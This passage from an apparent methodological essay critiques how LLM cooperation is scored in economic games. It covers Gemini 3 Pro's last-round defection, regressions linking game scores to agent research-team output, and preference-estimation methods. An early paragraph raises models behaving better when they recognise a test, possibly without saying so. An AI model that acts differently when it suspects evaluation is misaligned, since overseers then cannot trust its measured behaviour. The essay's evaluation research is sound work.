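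The reversed dilemma can expose a model that defects out of habit, but a model that cooperates out of habit would pass without taking the payoffs into account. To detect habitual cooperation, a researcher needs a game where the cooperative-sounding option hurts everyone, such as a public goods game with a multiplier of 0.5.

A model might also behave better because it recognises that it's being tested. No study seems to have measured this in economic games yet. *Value Leakage* (2026), which isn't about games, includes a scale for rating how clearly a model's reasoning shows awareness of a test, with 4 or more counting as aware. Researchers could apply it to game transcripts and compare cooperation in those rated aware with cooperation in the rest. But a model can react to a test without writing anything about it, so a low rating would be weak evidence that the model was unaware. Almost all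 of these games also look artificial when presented as bare payoff rules. If models suspect a test in all of them, that suspicion can't explain much of the difference between two games, although it could inflate the scores in both.

### Reading a conflict: Gemini 3 Pro

Suppose a buyer sees that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, but never in the last round.

The buyer should first check whether the measurement is reliable. Gemini 3 Pro's average comes from 61 games against fixed strategies, with a margin of about 9 points, and no combination of game and opponent was run more than once. That is too little data to compare it with GPT-4.1, which scored 53.7 per cent, but enough to establish that its cooperative choices fell from 33 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar fall, which makes a fault in one set of runs less likely. Nobody has tested the models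 with paraphrased versions of these games or with comprehension questions, so they may have misread the games. However, a model that had misunderstood the payoffs would have no obvious reason to change its behaviour in exactly the tenth round.

The behaviour changes in round ten because no further round follows. The rules, payoffs and labels are the same as in round nine, and the opponents are fixed programs. The change wasn't part of a gradual decline either, since cooperation was 54.1 per cent in both rounds eight and nine. Affonso also found that the Gemini 3 models' explanations often refer to trust and reputation until round nine, then switch to words such as "strategic" and "defect".

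A game of twenty rounds would test this. If the known ending causes the fall, it should move to round twenty, and it should disappear in a game with no announced end. A fall that stayed at round ten would suggest a memorised pattern.

A gap in a model's results is a finding in its own right if it persists when the test is repeated and reworded, and if it follows a condition that somebody can name. Gemini 3 Pro's gap follows such a condition, whether the round is the last, but it has been only partly tested for repetition and rewording. The model cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time before the last round and 0 per cent in the last round. An average would misrepresent this gap because it depends on how many rounds the researcher chose. If those rates held at other lengths, the model would score zero in a single-round game, 50 per cent in a five-round game and 59 per cent in a twenty-round game.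 Reporting the two rates separately describes the model better than any of these averages.

The buyer can then see which number fits the job. For an agent that reorders supplies from the same firms with no end date, the rate before the last round matters more. For one that handles one-off sales, or the final delivery under an expiring contract, the zero matters more, and the buyer should either choose another model or penalize defection. Holding back a final payment until both sides have delivered would work much like the contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' study, where Gemini 3 Flash did well. Neither number is enough for two Gemini 3 Pro agents dealing with each other, because Affonso never had the model play against a copy of itself or any other language model.

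## Whether game scores predict conduct in other settings

A buyer who picks an agent by its game results expects it to behave in much the same way at work. Predictive validity is the extent to which a score predicts something outside the test, such as how often a team of agents finishes a shared project. Calling a score a trait index implies that it can make such predictions. Buyers would probably use a bundle to make them too, even though that label doesn't imply that it can.

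To show that an index is useful, researchers should check both that it correlates with the outcome and whether the separate game scores predict the outcome better, because averaging can cancel out the differences between models that predict it. Suppose that, for the models in the three-model table, teams made up of copies of A finish 50 per cent of their projects, teams of B finish 75 per cent and teams of C finish 65 per cent. The fairness scores (0.20 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.50 for C) put the models in the right order, but the equal-weight index puts A first, although its teams finish the fewest projects. However, a regression on the separate scores can fit the data by chance when there are many games and few models. A fair comparison therefore tests both the index and the separate scores on models that were not used to fit either.

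The index should also predict better than general ability alone. A capable model may do well in games and at work simply because it understands instructions. The partial correlation shows what remains once ability is held constant:

partial correlation = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between index and outcome, *r*₂ between index and ability, and *r*₃ between outcome and ability. If these are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. The index then adds almost nothing to the prediction from an ordinary ability test, even though it correlates 0.5 with the outcome.

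### Forty-one models in games and in research teams

Kumar and colleagues tested separate game scores while controlling for ability. Their 41 models, which anyone can download, have between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Besides the weakest-link game and the two common-pool games from earlier sections, the models played three others:

- In the collective-risk game, ten players have ten rounds to put 100 tokens into a fund. If they fall short, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses all their savings.
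- In the public goods game, players divide ten tokens between themselves, their own group of five and a pool for all ten players. The measure is the amount they give to their group.
- In the O-Ring game, players take units from a shared pool to improve their work, and one poor worker can ruin a whole team's output.

The same models then worked as research teams. Four groups of two or three agents, all running on the same AI model, took turns to describe a dataset, build a predictive model, evaluate it and write a report. They shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports for accuracy (whether they found the patterns built into the data), quality (method and presentation) and completeness (how many of seven standard sections had real content). The 17,388 runs covered 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

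Each coefficient below is the predicted change in a grade, on a 0-to-1 scale, when a model's average in that game is one standard deviation higher and the other variables in the regression stay the same. The 95 per cent intervals are in brackets.

| Measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) | −0.039 (−0.065 to −0.013) | −0.096 (−0.146 to −0.045) |
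| Collective-risk contribution | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) | 0.013 (0.010 to 0.015) | −0.023 (−0.027 to −0.019) |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 (−0.028 to −0.017) | −0.162 (−0.176 to −0.148) | −0.232 (−0.254 to −0.210) |
| Common-pool extraction | −0.065 (−0.082 to −0.047) | 0.651 (0.597 to 0.705) | 0.043 (−0.041 to 0.130) |
| Extraction with sanctions | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | −0.520 (−0.578 to −0.464) | 0.311 (0.199 to 0.419) |
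| Public goods contribution | −0.052 (−0.070 to −0.034) | 0.151 (0.108 to 0.194) | −0.268 (−0.342 to −0.195) |

The regression also controls for the task, the budget, how much of the budget the agents could see, the size of the groups and whether the prompt asked agents to think about what others were thinking. These are the coefficients for ability and model type, with an asterisk where the interval includes zero:

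| Control | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.005 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.014 | −0.094 | −0.154 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.001* | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| Model size (logarithm) | 0.004* | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Reasoning version | −0.016 | −0.001* | −0.037 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is distinct from general ability, because the game scores still predict grades with these controls in place. But cooperative play didn't predict better reports in general. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote reports that were slightly more accurate, but less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that were better presented, but less accurate and less complete. The collective-risk game predicted almost nothing. The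 published interval for its accuracy coefficient is clearly above zero, but the effect would move a grade by only 0.002.

The published prompt for the public goods game gives the group size as eight instead of five, which may also have affected the results. A player who believed the prompt would expect to get back 0.25 tokens for each token given to the group instead of 0.4, so giving would look less attractive than it was.

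#### Which way the O-Ring measure runs

O-Ring withdrawal is the only game measure that predicts all three grades in the same direction. In this game, withdrawing means taking units from the pool to put into the team's work, so a free-rider would withdraw none. Kumar and colleagues write in their conclusion that models that "withdraw from joint processes" did worse, but that wording wrongly suggests free-riding.

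There are two teams of five and a pool of 200 units. Each player takes between 0 and 10 units and pays one point for each. A team's output is

output = 1,000 × share of the pool left × product of the five members' (units / 10)

If both teams produce at least 50, every player receives 20 points. When everyone takes 6 units, each team produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ = 54, and each player ends with 20 − 6 = 14 points. When everyone takes 5, each team produces only 23, so nobody gets the reward and each player loses 5 points. Taking more is therefore cooperative up to 6 units and wasteful above that.

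The coefficients are negative, so models that took more units wrote worse reports. Elsewhere, Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of conserving resources, which makes sense if most models took more than 6. If most took less, the coefficients would mean that free-riders wrote better reports. A straight line can't distinguish these cases. Groups whose members all take 8 units earn 12 points each, while groups whose members all take 4 lose 4 points each, yet the coefficient predicts better reports from a model that takes 4. Kumar and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could check by replacing the number of units taken with its distance from 6.

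#### The two common-pool games

The common-pool coefficients for quality are the largest in the table, with opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. They imply that one extra standard deviation of extraction in the plain game, with extraction in the other version held fixed, would raise quality by 0.65, from a baseline of 0.60 to about 1.25, which is above the maximum of 1. Probably very few models take much more than average in one version and an average amount in the other. When two predictors overlap this much, a regression can give them large opposite coefficients that depend on small differences between them.

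The contrast may reflect how models respond to the threat of punishment, as Kumar and colleagues believe, but overlap between the two extraction measures is a simpler explanation. They left out one ability benchmark because it had a correlation of 0.87 with another, and it would help to check the correlation between the extraction measures too. Adding the two coefficients gives a more cautious reading, in which a model that takes one standard deviation more in both versions would score 0.045 lower on accuracy, 0.13 higher on quality and 0.35 higher on completeness.

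A robustness check supports this caution. Kumar and colleagues' main analysis used the science grades to help estimate each model's disposition in the games, so the outcome could influence its own predictors. When they estimated dispositions from the games alone, the coefficient for quality fell from 0.651 to 0.418 in the plain common-pool game and shrank from −0.520 to −0.261 in the version with sanctions. The O-Ring coefficients changed much less. The weakest-link coefficient for completeness went from −0.096 to −0.022, with an interval that included zero.

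#### What one average would have lost

Kumar and colleagues didn't test an average of the six games, but their coefficients can be used to estimate what it would predict. Suppose a model is one standard deviation more prosocial than average in every game, counting lower extraction and lower O-Ring withdrawal as prosocial. Adding up the coefficients, with signs reversed for those two measures, predicts 0.04 higher accuracy, 0.16 higher quality and 0.51 lower completeness. The coefficients from the robustness check give 0.04 higher, 0.04 higher and 0.22 lower. If higher O-Ring withdrawal counts as prosocial instead, the predicted differences in accuracy and quality are also negative.

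No real model is likely to be that prosocial in all six games, so these aren't realistic forecasts, but they show that an equal-weight average would combine scores that predict in opposite directions. The average would probably lose most of the scores' ability to predict accuracy and quality, and a buyer who chose the model with the highest average might get less complete reports.

The games also differ greatly in difficulty. In the weakest-link game, about 64 per cent of play was near the optimum (0 on Kumar and colleagues' "Pareto proximity" scale), compared with 2.4 per cent in the public goods game and 0.5 per cent in the common-pool game. An index that counted only near-optimal play would therefore show almost no difference between models in the common-pool game, although some larger models took 4 to 5 units on average and several small ones took nearly 10.

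Those small models also chose nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game. They seem to pick extreme numbers whatever the rules. A model that chooses 10 in both games gets a perfect score in one and zero in the other. It averages 0.5, the same as a model that chooses 5 in both, but a reader can see from the separate scores that it picks extreme numbers.

#### How strong the evidence is

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. A model's game scores are the same in all its science runs, so there are really only 41 cases for estimating the effects of six games and five ability or model measures. The published equation has no term for the remaining differences between models, and so treats about 85 results from one model as if they were independent. The usual correction multiplies the width of an interval by

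√(1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of results per model and *ρ* is the share of the unexplained variance that lies between models. If *ρ* were only 0.1, the intervals would be about three times as wide. The accuracy coefficients for the weakest-link and public goods games could then be zero, while the O-Ring coefficients would still be clearly negative.

Some of the effects are also small compared with the error in the grades. Two human experts graded 50 reports, and GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy grades differed from theirs by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. The weakest-link coefficient for accuracy corresponds to less than 0.1 points on that scale.

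The shared budget may not have been much of a constraint either. At the published prices, a run with the median number of input and output tokens would cost about 15 cents, less than a third of the smallest budget. Only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents. The size of the budget had no clear effect on any grade. The work was therefore a weak test of restraint with shared resources, which the common-pool game is meant to measure.

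The grades also measure how good the work was, not how considerately the agents behaved. Kumar and colleagues looked at conduct more directly by counting cooperative and self-interested phrases in the agents' discussions. Models that played closer to the optimum didn't use significantly more or fewer phrases of either kind. Counting phrases misses a lot of conduct, though. A test of whether agents share credit or leave enough budget for others would be closer to what a prosociality index is supposed to predict.

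The games are a quick way to screen models. A run of all six takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for one science project. But Kumar and colleagues recommend about 20 runs for a reliable estimate, which take as long as three science projects. The games therefore save the most time for a buyer who can use the same scores for many kinds of work. The regression explains 30 per cent of the variance in accuracy, 53 per cent in quality and 29 per cent in completeness, but only for the models used to fit it. So before relying on the scores, a buyer would want to see predictions for new models, preferably from developers outside the original sample.

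### Estimating preferences instead of averaging scores

Another approach is to estimate a model's preferences from its choices, then use them to predict its behaviour in a new game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, call their version the Preference-Behavior Model. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule the model could read in advance. Choices also affected an environmental score that had no monetary value.

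#### The utility function

The method gives every outcome a utility:

utility = (1/10) × {*m* × [(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff] − *q* × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + *e* × environment}

The material weight *m* is how much the two payoffs count toward utility. The altruism share *a* divides that weight between them, from 0 if all of it goes to the model's own payoff to 1 if all of it goes to its partner's. The inequality weight *q* lowers utility as the gap between the payoffs grows, or raises it if *q* is negative. The environmental weight *e* applies to the environmental score. *m*, *e* and the absolute value of *q* must add up to 1, so they show relative priorities. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens a player receives each round, only sets the unit.

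Suppose a model can either take 12 tokens and give its partner 4, or give them both 9, and neither option affects the environment. A model that cares only about its own payoff takes the 12. A model that weights both payoffs equally chooses the even split, because the average is 9 instead of 8. So does a model with no altruism that puts half its weight on avoiding inequality. Because one choice can't distinguish these last two motives, Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, with different payoffs, starting gaps between players and environmental effects.

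#### Separating preferences from mistakes

Models don't always choose the option with the highest utility, even by their own standards. A low contribution could mean that a model cares little about its partner, or that it didn't think about later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate five features of decision-making along with the preferences:

- Precision is how reliably the model chooses options with higher utility.
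- Discounting is how much less it values later rounds.
- Short-sightedness is how often it considers only the current round.
- Repetition is its tendency to repeat or avoid its previous choice.
- The lapse rate is how often it chooses at random.

Without repetition or lapses, the odds of choosing one option over another are e raised to the power of precision times the difference in utility. For a purely selfish model, one extra token in the last round adds 0.1 to utility, so with a precision of 20, the model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose an option worth one token more.

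The fitting procedure looks for combinations of preferences and decision features that make the observed choices likely. Repeating some scenarios ten times shows how much a model's choices vary when nothing has changed. Games of different lengths help separate short-sightedness from selfishness, because a model can't be short-sighted in a single-round game. Several combinations may still fit about equally well, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique separation.

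#### Preference tests and play

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 preference tests, ten established and five new. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between tokens for itself and a benefit to the environment, such as retiring carbon emission permits.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models had an altruism share of about 0.5 in the tests, meaning they weighted their own and the recipient's payoffs roughly equally. In all three games, the share was close to 0, and environmental weights were also much lower than in the tests. Predictions of each game's last round based on preferences from the tests underestimated the model's own payoff in all nine combinations of model and game. Poor planning can't explain this, because there is nothing left to plan for in a last round.

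The different settings might explain part of the gap. The environmental tests involved a stated cause or real emission permits, while the games used abstract environmental units. The recipient in the tests was also passive, while the partner in the games made choices too. But an index that averaged dictator gifts with public goods contributions would hide the same difference between passive recipients and partners who make choices.

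The tests did better when Abels and colleagues told the models what to value. They wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about other people's payoffs, and included a control condition without a persona. One persona cares about nothing, so only the other 23 have target weights. The correlation between target and estimated weights was 0.83 in the tests, 0.87 in the common-pool game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.92 in the collective-risk game.

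Despite those correlations, the estimated weights can be far from their targets. The purely environmental persona has a target weight of 1. Its average estimate was 0.95 in the tests, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. For personas that care only about payoffs, the material weight averaged 0.98 in the games and 0.63 in the tests.

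#### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues tested whether the estimates carry over by fitting the parameters in one game and using them, unadjusted, to predict choices in another. Three models and six ordered pairs of games gave 18 comparisons. The benchmark was a perfect planner that follows the persona's target weights.

The transferred parameters predicted the exact choice about as well as the benchmark or better in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The three exceptions were Qwen's two transfers to the common-pool game and Muse's transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game. On a score that also gives credit for near misses, the transferred parameters beat the benchmark in all 18. The collective-risk game gave the best predictions for both other games in all three models. Predictions of overall payoffs and environmental effects were more mixed.

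This is good evidence that something carries over from game to game, but the benchmark, a perfect planner, was fairly easy to beat on some measures. It gives almost no probability to mistakes, so it scores badly whenever a model makes one. The model's average cooperation rate in the first game would be a more relevant benchmark. The comparisons also use personas, which range from wanting to help only others to wanting as much inequality as possible. Differences that large carry over more easily than the differences between ordinary models that an index would rank. With only three models, the study can't show whether the method would rank unprompted models correctly.

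#### What this offers and assumes

The main advantage of the estimates over averaging is that they can take a game's rules into account. Suppose a model makes no mistakes and chooses only by payoffs, with a weight of 0.8 on its own and 0.2 on its partner's, which is an altruism share of 0.2. In a single-round public goods game, each token it contributes returns 0.6 to itself and gives its partner 0.8. Contributing a token changes its weighted payoff by 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16, so it keeps the token. If the token instead returns 0.9 to itself and gives its partner 0.6, the change is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.04, so it contributes. Its cooperation rate is 0 per cent in the first game and 100 per cent in the second. The average therefore depends on which games the researcher picked, even though the altruism share is 0.2 in both.

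The result is still a profile of several weights, and somebody would have to decide how to turn it into a ranking. For example, it isn't obvious that an altruism share of 1, which means ignoring oneself, should score higher than a share of 0.5, which means caring equally about both players.

The method also assumes that the utility function includes the motives that matter. The function has no term for returning a favour or punishing a defector, although behaviour in the previous round strongly affected many models, as the last section showed. It penalises a payoff gap equally whether the model is ahead or behind. The partners' rules were public, so a model never had to guess what its partner would do. With an unknown partner, a model that expected to be exploited might defect, and the method could score its caution as selfishness. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game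 and persona, so they couldn't check whether different wording would change the estimates.

### What people's game results predict

Studies of people show how well to expect game scores to predict conduct in other settings, because people also cooperate outside the laboratory. In *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022) combined choices by 897 New Zealanders in the dictator, trust, public goods and stag hunt games into a single factor. They compared this factor with answers to a national survey, controlling for age, gender, ethnicity, education, political party and personality.

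People who cooperated more in the games were slightly more likely to report making sacrifices for the environment, such as driving less or paying higher prices. The correlation was 0.10, so cooperation in the games accounted for about 1 per cent of the variance in reported sacrifices. Its correlation with believing in and worrying about climate change was 0.16. Both correlations are statistically significant but far too weak to predict what a particular person will do.

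The environmental measure was a single question about people's own behaviour, which nobody observed. Relying on one question would add noise and lower the correlation, but self-reporting might raise it if people who like to appear generous do so in both the survey and the games. Most or all of the survey answers also seem to predate the games, since Claessens and colleagues recruited players from people who had already taken the survey. The study therefore shows that game choices correlate with reported behaviour, but not that they predict later conduct.

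Claessens and colleagues also cite a field study of groups that manage shared forests. Groups with more conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when they expect others to, had more crop trees per hectare. The study measured how people's contributions depended on others, not how much they contributed on average. Two models with the same average cooperation rate could differ greatly on this measure, so an index of averages might miss what matters for managing a shared resource. Several other studies that Claessens and colleagues cite found a link between behaviour in games and reported environmental behaviour, but at least one found none.

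A language model can work in thousands of nearly identical situations, so its game scores might predict its conduct better than people's scores predict theirs. But a sentence in the prompt can change its behaviour, which could make its scores less predictive. Research on people can't settle which effect is stronger.

### Prosocial conduct that the games leave out

Zhou and colleagues argue that economic games are too narrow and that one-off games can't show how behaviour changes over time or under unfair rules. They therefore placed simulated people in a network where each could see what some of the others did in everyday situations such as volunteering and sharing information. When some of these people received less recognition or bore a greater burden for the same act, prosocial intentions fell, and the decline spread through the network.

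The objection about coverage is strongest for a bundle index. If people care whether an agent shares useful information or helps without being asked, an index based only on games about dividing money leaves out part of what they mean by prosocial. Narrow coverage matters less for a trait index, because how an agent divides money could still predict whether it helps and shares information if one disposition causes all three. Zhou and colleagues don't test that, since their models didn't also play the standard games.

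Their own scores measure only stated intentions. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for people, but a model gives up nothing by saying it would volunteer. The preference tests in the study by Abels and colleagues made models choose between tokens for themselves and for others, and still overestimated how much weight the models would give a partner's interests in a game, so stated intentions could easily be even less reliable.

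A better test would give agents everyday tasks in which helping takes some of their own time or budget. For example, an agent might find an error in another team's data and have to decide whether to use tokens to report it. Researchers could record what each model does, then compare how well an index, the separate game scores and an ability benchmark predict the behaviour of models left out of the fitting.
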